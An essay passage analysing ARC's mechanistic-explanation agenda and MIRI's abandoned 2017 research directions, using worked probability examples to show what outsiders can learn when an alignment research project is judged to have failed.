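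After returning, Christiano replied to Matolcsi point by point. ARC now intends to explain everything that follows from calculation alone, including the value of a queen, and to accept brute facts only if they are simple and concern data from the outside world. A network needs only a few parameters to record that "Obama" follows "Barack", but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that favors simple facts should never adopt it as a starting point.

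ARC also no longer plans to choose which behaviours deserve an explanation. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes to find a single explanation of roughly the same size that can answer typical questions about the network. Unimportant details would make the estimator run longer but would not lengthen the explanation. ARC would learn facts about the outside world through the same kind of training that the network went through, which should produce roughly the facts that the network uses. The facts about apples and the Moon could then remain separate. Christiano said this part of the plan had received less attention than the others.

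Christiano simply agreed with one of Matolcsi's points, that if an AI system builds another to do its job, ARC's methods don't guarantee that the second will be aligned. ARC would try to help the first system as it tries to help human researchers, by giving it good techniques.

Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but no longer felt familiar enough with the work to assess it. The replies seem to turn some objections that the goal may be impossible into objections that it is far off. ARC no longer has to find a principled boundary between the facts it explains and the ones it accepts, but it has to explain far more. Christiano conceded that the agenda now looks a lot more ambitious, but thought it was also easier to prove wrong. A network that only sorts numbers or plays a board game involves no facts about the outside world, so if ARC can't explain it, the data can't be the reason.

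### What ARC can and cannot explain

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) best results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, with randomly chosen parameters. Its method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics, such as averages and spreads, for each layer in turn. For wide networks, this estimates the average output with substantially less computation than sampling. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on the method.

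Random networks have learned nothing, so they have no hidden goals for an estimator to find. Trained networks are much harder for an estimator, even when they are tiny. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, in January 2026. ARC has spent the longest on a family of models trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

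| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | What ARC had explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | All of it, far more cheaply than by sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less all of it, for about the cost of sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | What about 5 of its 16 neurons do |

The smallest of the three networks takes two inputs, so the second-largest number is the smaller one. ARC showed that the inputs fall into six regions, and that the network's calculation takes a different simple form in each. The answer is always right in four regions, and would always be right in the other two if two coefficients were exactly equal. They are equal to within about 1 part in 2,000. This mismatch implies an error rate of around 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

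ARC tests whether such an explanation is complete by measuring, in bits, the coincidences it leaves unexplained. A fact that was about equally likely to be true or false counts as one bit. Here ARC checked the signs and rough sizes of the parameters (14 bits), made four comparisons (4 bits) and found two near-equalities of 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits. Training could plausibly have needed about 40 bits of selection to find this network, and if it did, the explanation is complete.

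The same approach fails for larger networks because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the 432-parameter model, ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest number excluding one recent entry. It used this idea to build a better network by hand, with 99% accuracy. But most of the remaining neurons have denser connections, and small errors in ARC's approximations accumulate. ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. It said doing so for most of the larger models would be a major research breakthrough.

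Christiano confirmed after returning that ARC still couldn't explain these models. A commenter replied with what they called an exact calculation of the 432-parameter model's accuracy, but the code was private and Christiano didn't respond to the claim in that discussion. The calculated accuracy matched a sampled one to six decimal places, although an estimate from a million inputs would normally be off by about 0.0002. This suggests that both figures came from the same set of inputs, and a calculation that depends on particular inputs isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense.

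Even success on these models would leave much of the plan unfinished. ARC has no non-trivial case in which it fully understands how to turn a network's structure into advice, and Winer wrote that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Winer also thought the most neglected part of the agenda was the question of what to align a model to. A commenter on Christiano's post made the related objection that whether an action is helpful or manipulative depends on what people wanted and on the circumstances, which aren't recorded in the network's parameters. ARC's tools might still establish narrower facts, such as how often a model would trigger a particular detector.

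### Christiano's two bets

Christiano's case for ARC rests mainly on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls tend to gather on one side of the table, physicists will keep working until they find out why, and in essentially every such case people have eventually succeeded. Christiano thinks this is very likely to hold for neural networks, which are more complicated than anything mathematicians have explained but, on this view, no different in kind.

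The other bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and could usually explain them the same way. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train networks, finds much more complicated patterns, and ARC hopes it could find their explanations too. Christiano gives this less than even odds. The mathematical record may make explanation look easier than it is, because mathematicians mostly study patterns simple enough for a person to notice, and the patterns in a neural network need not be that simple.

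Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently for trained models, extending the methods to real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. Christiano thinks the next few years of ARC's work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by only a couple of per cent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. The reduction is smaller than 10% because success wouldn't remove all the risk, and somebody might have found the same methods without ARC. If success halved the risk, and ARC's current work accounted for 40% of the chance of success, the reduction would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2%.

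Christiano also thinks there is a significant chance that a failure would become clear within 6 to 12 months. ARC has a fairly definite test, since it is prepared to give up on any method whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training the network.

Simply averaging the two people's estimates would be a mistake. Matolcsi was nervous about giving a figure of roughly zero, but reasoned that with so much at stake, any higher figure would have been an argument for staying at ARC. Christiano published his 10% estimate in a post he also used to recruit staff. People who give an agenda no chance are more likely to leave than people who give it some chance, so current staff will usually rate it more favourably than everyone who has worked on it would as a group. According to Matolcsi, ARC's staff usually gave its ambitious plans a 10 to 20% chance before the change of direction. Christiano's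 figure is at the bottom of that range despite a year of progress, though the closer deadline may have cancelled out some of the gain.

### What a failure would mean for outsiders

Christiano hasn't broken the 10% down into factors. The following numbers are illustrative, chosen to fit the description of the first bet as very likely and the second as below even odds:

0.9 (explanations exist) × 0.4 (finding them is tractable) × 0.28 (ARC finishes in time) ≈ 0.10

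The last number is whatever makes the product 10%, so it also covers other things that have to go right, such as handling real-world data. In the numerical model's notation, q is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, and F is 0.28.

On these numbers ARC fails about 90% of the time. The table shows how often each factor would be responsible.

| What went wrong | Share of failures | What an outsider should conclude |
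|---|---|---|
| Some behaviour has no good explanation | 11% | No one can rely on full explanations, so aim for weaker assurances |
| Explanations exist, but finding them is intractable | 60% | Change method, or explain only small or specially designed networks |
| The work was tractable but too slow | 29% | Continue if the deadline is later or AI can speed up the work |

A failure of the first kind would matter outside ARC too, because anyone who hopes to understand a whole network, including the OpenAI researchers who build sparse models, needs its behaviour to have reasons. They would want to know how common the exceptions were, because a single behaviour that nobody could explain would defeat a guarantee covering every network but might not matter much for the networks that companies train.

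If ARC concluded that finding explanations is intractable, outsiders would need to know why. ARC might have shown that the compute needed by every method of a certain type grows faster than the compute needed for training, which would be a good reason for everyone to abandon that type. Or it might have spent a year on the 432-parameter model and run out of ideas, in which case another group could reasonably try different ones. In either case, people who could use a thousand times as much compute to explain a network as to train it, perhaps because the network was small, might carry on.

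If ARC announced a failure in early 2027, the failure would probably concern one of the two bets, because ARC would normally discover that it had run out of time only when superhuman AI had arrived or was about to. An early announcement would therefore be more informative than a late one for researchers who expect AI to take longer.

Outsiders can also put in their own numbers. Someone who thinks explanations probably exist but shares most of Matolcsi's pessimism about finding them might use 0.02 for the second factor, which gives an overall chance of 0.5%, and only 1.8% even with unlimited time. Someone who accepts Christiano's view of the research but expects AGI in 2050 might use 0.7 for the third factor, which gives 25%.

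The main news since the summer concerns this third factor. In September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI might fully automate AI research in several months to several years, and put the risk of irreversibly losing control of AI at 4% over the next year. In the November interview with Patel, Christiano said the risk of a takeover in the following year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

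Suppose that in the summer Christiano had given only a 10% chance of superintelligence within a year, and that ARC couldn't finish that soon. Raising the chance to the one in three he gave in November would lower the "in time" factor from 0.28 to about 0.21 and the overall chance from 10% to about 7.5%. Faster AI could also speed up ARC's own work, which would offset some of the loss. The other two factors would stay the same, so this is no reason for a researcher with longer timelines to think less of the agenda.

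By then, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published little that would change the other two factors. In mid-November, the newest post on its blog was still Winer's overview from June. A few quiet months are weak evidence of trouble, especially since Christiano didn't expect a failure to become clear before early 2027. Before then, a method that estimated the 432-parameter model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling would be a good sign, particularly if it also worked on the other networks in the collection with little extra human effort.

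## Verdicts that give several reasons at once

ARC has published its bets, its test models and a rule for giving up on a method, so if it announces a failure, outsiders should be able to work out roughly what went wrong. They had much less information in December 2020, when MIRI announced that the research its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, was unsure whether MIRI had done the work badly, the domain was inherently too difficult or the underlying theory was flawed. He had also lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly for a field with a deadline.

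Other researchers needed to know whether MIRI had failed because it made avoidable mistakes or because the theory was wrong, since a second team could succeed only in the first case.

### The research directions of 2017

MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent because developers can't easily tell what a network trained that way is aiming at. According to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), the new method would have to apply about as broadly as gradient descent and produce systems that people could understand and align from the start, but it wouldn't have to be as fast or as easy to use.

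MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that people could understand as thinking, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had started a forerunner of the work around 2015. Staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic.

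MIRI published almost nothing else about the technical content. It judged its progress by "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares gave the example of infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 and Soares at age 10. By 20, Soares could think about it clearly, using concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. MIRI hoped to make ideas such as "optimisation" and "alignment" similarly clear. Outsiders could hardly measure this progress, because it happened mostly in the researchers' heads.

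A year before the announcement, MIRI (2019) reported in an appeal to donors that progress was slower than expected but steady. Soares felt less confused every week. For example, researchers might notice that order theory (the mathematics of ranking and comparison) was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems. Soares expected exciting results "reasonably soon", and MIRI planned to hire about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

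A year without those results can't easily explain why the leaders gave up. Suppose that in December 2019 they were 70% sure the theory was sound, and thought a sound theory had a 60% chance of producing an exciting result within a year. By the formula in the numerical model, a year without one should have lowered their confidence to 48%, a weak reason to abandon a three-year project. Either they had been much surer of quick results, or something else had changed.

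During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved to quieter places, where they lived and worked together. They felt they were getting feedback sooner and spending more of their effort on experiments that could settle important questions. MIRI described the move away from the 2017 directions as the biggest change of plan to come out of this. Some of those experiments may therefore have counted against the theory, but MIRI didn't describe them.

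### What Soares meant by "failed"

Soares defined the failure to mean that neither he nor Yudkowsky had "sufficient hope" in the project to keep putting their main efforts into it. In the numerical model, this means that their expected value of continuing had fallen below C, the value of their best alternative. It doesn't mean that q, the chance that the method can work at all, was near zero. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and some staff stayed on the project to try to rescue it.

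Oddly, MIRI had no particular alternative in mind. Its leaders were still pessimistic about most approaches that other groups had proposed and were looking for a plan that might work. So C was the value of an open-ended search. People who prefer such a search to their own three-year project have probably become quite pessimistic about the project, unless they think very highly of the search.

In a shorter account in its newsletter, MIRI said that it had made less concrete progress than it expected, was scaling back the work and wanted approaches with better odds. The newsletter left out the three possible causes, the deadline and the remaining hope in the theory.

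### The agenda that MIRI kept

MIRI was still pursuing its mathematical work on agent foundations when it made the 2020 announcement, although some readers took the announcement to mean that it was giving that work up. MIRI had published the agenda in 2014, and in 2018 it described the work as a major focus that it was pursuing in parallel with the new directions. In the announcement, MIRI recommended two new pieces of agent foundations research. One was Scott Garrabrant's way of describing agency, in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one divides up the situation. The other was Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's work on how to reason well when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering.

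The confusion is understandable, because MIRI had said that the 2017 directions tackled the same sort of problem from new angles and that people who weren't excited by its earlier theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work. But a student who left agent foundations because "MIRI's research had failed" would have been reacting to a verdict on a different agenda. The Agent Foundations team stayed at MIRI for another three and a half years. In 2024, MIRI announced that the team would leave at the end of June to continue its work independently.

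Soares and Yudkowsky could have moved their main efforts to agent foundations but chose to look for something new, so the announcement wasn't an endorsement of that work either.

MIRI also had a third agenda, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, which it cut back in 2017. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) explains that this work had proved "less obviously tractable" than the others. A later passage, about spending, mentions that the researchers working on it had moved on to other projects. Perhaps they left because the problems were too hard, or perhaps the problems looked less tractable once the people best able to work on them had gone. An outsider can't tell which, and only the first would give another group a reason to avoid this agenda.

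### What secrecy cost

MIRI kept the new work private from the beginning. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) describes a plan to publish nothing from it until at least late 2017, because the results might help other people build AGI sooner. By late 2018, MIRI kept most of its research private unless it had a specific reason to release it.

MIRI had sensible reasons for withholding its research. It could safely publish ideas like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers to track rounding errors, but doesn't make computers faster. But probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, and MIRI couldn't tell in advance whether its own ideas would prove as useful for building AI. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this. MIRI also doubted that half-formed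 ideas would help anyone. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and most scientists did better to wait for James Clerk Maxwell's equations.

MIRI expected the policy to have several drawbacks, including less outside feedback, fewer collaborators and more difficulty raising money. It didn't mention what would happen if it gave up on the research. Maxwell could use Faraday's notes because he could read them, but when MIRI stopped, outsiders could not check its theory, look for mistakes in its tests or continue the work. A new team would have had to start from the fact that MIRI used Haskell and a short list of themes.

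Secrecy may also have contributed to the failure, because a closed group is less likely to hear that it is making a mistake. If poor execution was the problem, a few more critical readers might have caught it. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who worked at MIRI, preferred to work "around the edges" of its private projects, partly because some of his own work needed much more outside feedback than he could get in private.

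Donors had run into the same difficulty before the project failed. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists eight possible reasons why a December campaign with a target of $1 million raised only $601,120. One is that several donors disagreed with MIRI's secrecy or felt they lacked the information to compare it with other charities. MIRI didn't know how much each reason had mattered, much as outsiders would soon be unable to tell how much each reason had contributed to the failure of its research.

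Giving up on the work removed some of the reasons for secrecy, but not the worry about helping people build AGI. How serious that worry was depended on why the project had failed. MIRI could safely have published a wrong theory as a warning, but publishing a correct theory that it had only executed badly would have been both more useful and more dangerous. Soares didn't know which was true, so it is hard to blame MIRI for being cautious.

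MIRI had options between full publication and full secrecy, though. It had said in 2018 that it might share some findings only with other closed safety groups. A reader commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal suggested that when a project was too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least publish its type, the hours spent on it and whether anyone was still working on it. Those details would not let another team rebuild the theory, but they would help a funder judge how thoroughly MIRI had tried.

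### Five questions to ask

A hypothetical example shows what the missing reason was worth. A second team can take up MIRI's project, where success is worth 100 points, or do other work worth 10. The team gives each of Soares's three explanations a one-third chance. It estimates its chance of success at 30% if MIRI executed the work badly, 5% if the domain was too difficult and zero if the theory was flawed. The project's expected value is about 11.7 points, slightly more than the other work, so the team should take it up. If MIRI could tell the team which explanation was true, the team would take up the project only if MIRI had executed the work badly, and would otherwise do the other work, for an expected value of about 16.7 points. Knowing the reason is therefore worth 5 points, half the value of the other work.

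A group may not know the reason for its decision, but it can still say what it would do if one input were different. Four of the following questions are about such hypotheticals or about what evidence would change the group's mind, and the last is about what the group leaves behind.

1. Would you resume if the deadline moved by twenty years?
2. Would you resume with ten times the staff?
3. Would you fund another group to do it?
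4. Which result would show that the theory is wrong?
5. What have you published that a successor could use?

A group that would resume its work if it expected AGI later has a timeline problem. One that wouldn't must think that the method can't work or that its people have something better to do even in the long run. MIRI gave slow progress as part of the reason for its verdict, and many of its staff still had hope in the theory, so it would probably have put more effort into the work if it had expected AGI twenty years later. But it didn't say when it expected AGI or how long it thought the work would take. If it expected AGI in 15 years and the work to take 20, a reader who expected AGI in 30 years should have continued, but the same reader should have stopped if MIRI expected the work to take a century. MIRI's 2024 update was clearer on this point, since it said that a policy that gave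 researchers more years could make success more likely.

If a group would resume its agenda with more time but not with more people, the work probably has to happen in sequence. If more people would be enough, a funder may be able to solve the problem. MIRI didn't address this in 2020, and its earlier statements support both possibilities. In 2018 it said that good engineers could now speed up its research, which had previously needed an unusual kind of mathematician. It also said that describing the alignment problem precisely would probably take a series of insights, each dependent on earlier ones. Its spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, and it roughly doubled its research team in the two years to December 2019. This growth suggests a general lack of money wasn't the main obstacle, though some of the money paid for the pandemic moves and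 some of the new staff worked on other things.

A group that stops work only because of comparative advantage should support funding someone else to continue it. ARIA would presumably have opposed such funding for its machine-learning project, because it expected AI companies to do the work anyway. MIRI didn't say whether it wanted another group to continue, but it kept some people on the rescue attempt, so it apparently thought the work still had some value. Other staff left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them. A funder who wanted a successor team could have started with them, if MIRI had let them take what they knew with them.

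If a group names a result that would refute its theory, outsiders can check whether anyone has found it. MIRI had views about which short-term achievements would indicate progress, but it didn't publish them, so outsiders couldn't see which ones had failed to appear. It had been more open about its agent foundations agenda. In March 2017, Soares predicted how much public progress MIRI would make on each part of that agenda, on a scale from 1 to 5, and MIRI later published its own scores. Decision theory got the 3 that Soares had predicted. Robust delegation, which includes the problem of how an agent can trust a more capable successor, got a 4 instead of the predicted 1. MIRI scored its own work, but a similar record for the 2017 directions would have shown whether MIRI became disappointed with them gradually or all at once.

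MIRI had published its aims and general approach, but no theory, code or list of failed attempts that another team could use. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also gave several reasons for changing direction, but it had published its experiments on sparse autoencoders, so other researchers could look for flaws in them.

### What each reason would mean for other people

Soares's phrase "inherent difficulty of the domain" could mean that the work would take more time than anyone has or that it could never succeed. The table lists these as separate reasons, along with the reasons MIRI didn't mention.

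| If the reason is | Researcher with the same timelines | Researcher with longer timelines | Funder | Team with strong AI assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Stop, unless partial results would help | Continue, and start soon | Fund it as a bet on a late deadline | Continue if AI speeds up this work more than it brings the deadline closer |
| Poor execution | Retry if a better-run project could finish | Retry | Back a new team that can name the mistakes | Redo the doubtful experiments first |
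| The group has better things to do | Continue if you have less to give up | Continue if you have less to give up | Look for a successor | Continue if AI can supply the skills you lack |
| Too many people already | Count who is left, then decide | Count who is left, then decide | Fund neglected approaches | Use the AI on neglected approaches |
| The method cannot work | Change method | Change method | Pay for a full account of why | Look for methods that the argument doesn't cover |
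| The problem has no solution as posed | Restate the problem | Restate the problem | Fund a weaker goal | Check the proof, then restate the problem |

Longer timelines change the advice mainly in the first two rows. If a group stopped for one of the other four reasons, the advice changes little for a researcher who disagrees with the group only about the deadline.

A funder can lose more by abandoning a sound theory because the first team made mistakes than by paying for a second attempt at a method that can't work. The second attempt wastes a grant, but abandoning the theory may end the only project of its kind, since the people disperse and, in a case like MIRI's, their notes stay private. A small grant to write up what happened, even for a few trusted readers, would often be a better first step than funding a new team or giving up.

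### Groups that don't know why they failed

Demanding a reason from people who don't have one may seem unfair, because research fails in confusing ways. Soares's admission of uncertainty was more useful than a confident guess would have been. It also suggests that MIRI probably had no experiment or proof that clearly refuted the theory in December 2020, since Soares would presumably have known from such a result that the theory was to blame.

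People who don't know the cause can still say how likely they think each one is. Suppose Soares had given a 50% chance to poor execution, 30% to the difficulty of the domain and 20% to a flawed theory. The second team's average would then be 16.5 points, well above the 10 it could earn elsewhere. With 10% for execution, 30% for the domain and 60% for the theory, the average would be 4.5, and the team should do something else. Even very rough percentages could be enough for the team to decide.

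A more serious worry is that groups may answer in whatever way makes them look best. A group that says it would resume the work if it had twenty more years will probably never have to prove it, and "we ran out of time" is less embarrassing than "we had the wrong idea". Outsiders should therefore look at what a group does as well as what it says. At MIRI, some people who knew the work well chose to continue it, which would have been strange if everyone there thought the theory was hopeless.

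The reasons don't necessarily become clearer with time. In the 2025 discussion, the same reader asked MIRI what its past projects showed about its ability to carry out new ones. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, couldn't offer a comparison useful to an outsider, because MIRI intended to try things unlike its past work. The employee did think MIRI's private estimates of a project's chances had been fairly accurate. If so, publishing an estimate at the start of each project would give outsiders something to check if the project failed.

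### When several weak reasons add up

A group may also be right to leave even though none of its reasons would be enough alone. Suppose an agenda starts with a q of 0.6 and an F, the chance of finishing in time, of 0.15. Success is worth 100 points, so the agenda is worth 9, and the group's best alternative is worth 5. The agenda is still worth 6 if disappointing experiments lower q to 0.4, or if the group instead comes to expect an earlier deadline and F falls to 0.1. But if both happen, the agenda is worth 4, and the group should stop.

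MIRI had doubts about its execution, the domain, the theory and the time available, and Soares called the slow pace only "part of the reason" for losing hope. Leaving the agenda could have been a good decision even if MIRI never found out which doubt was correct.

However, a decision of this kind applies to fewer other people. In the example, a reader who accepts the disappointing experimental results but expects a later deadline would put F back to 0.15, get 6 points and continue. A reader who shares the group's timelines but thinks it misread its experiments would also continue. Only people who accept both changes, and whose alternatives are about as good as the group's, should also quit the agenda.

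If each reason is strong enough by itself, though, a reader who rejects one should still stop. Suppose q had fallen to 0.1 and F to 0.02. A reader who rejected the bad news about q would get 1.2 points, and one who rejected the bad news about F would get 1.5, neither of which justifies continuing. Two groups can therefore give the same two reasons but imply opposite advice for readers who reject one of them. A group that gives several reasons should say whether it would have stopped for any one of them alone.
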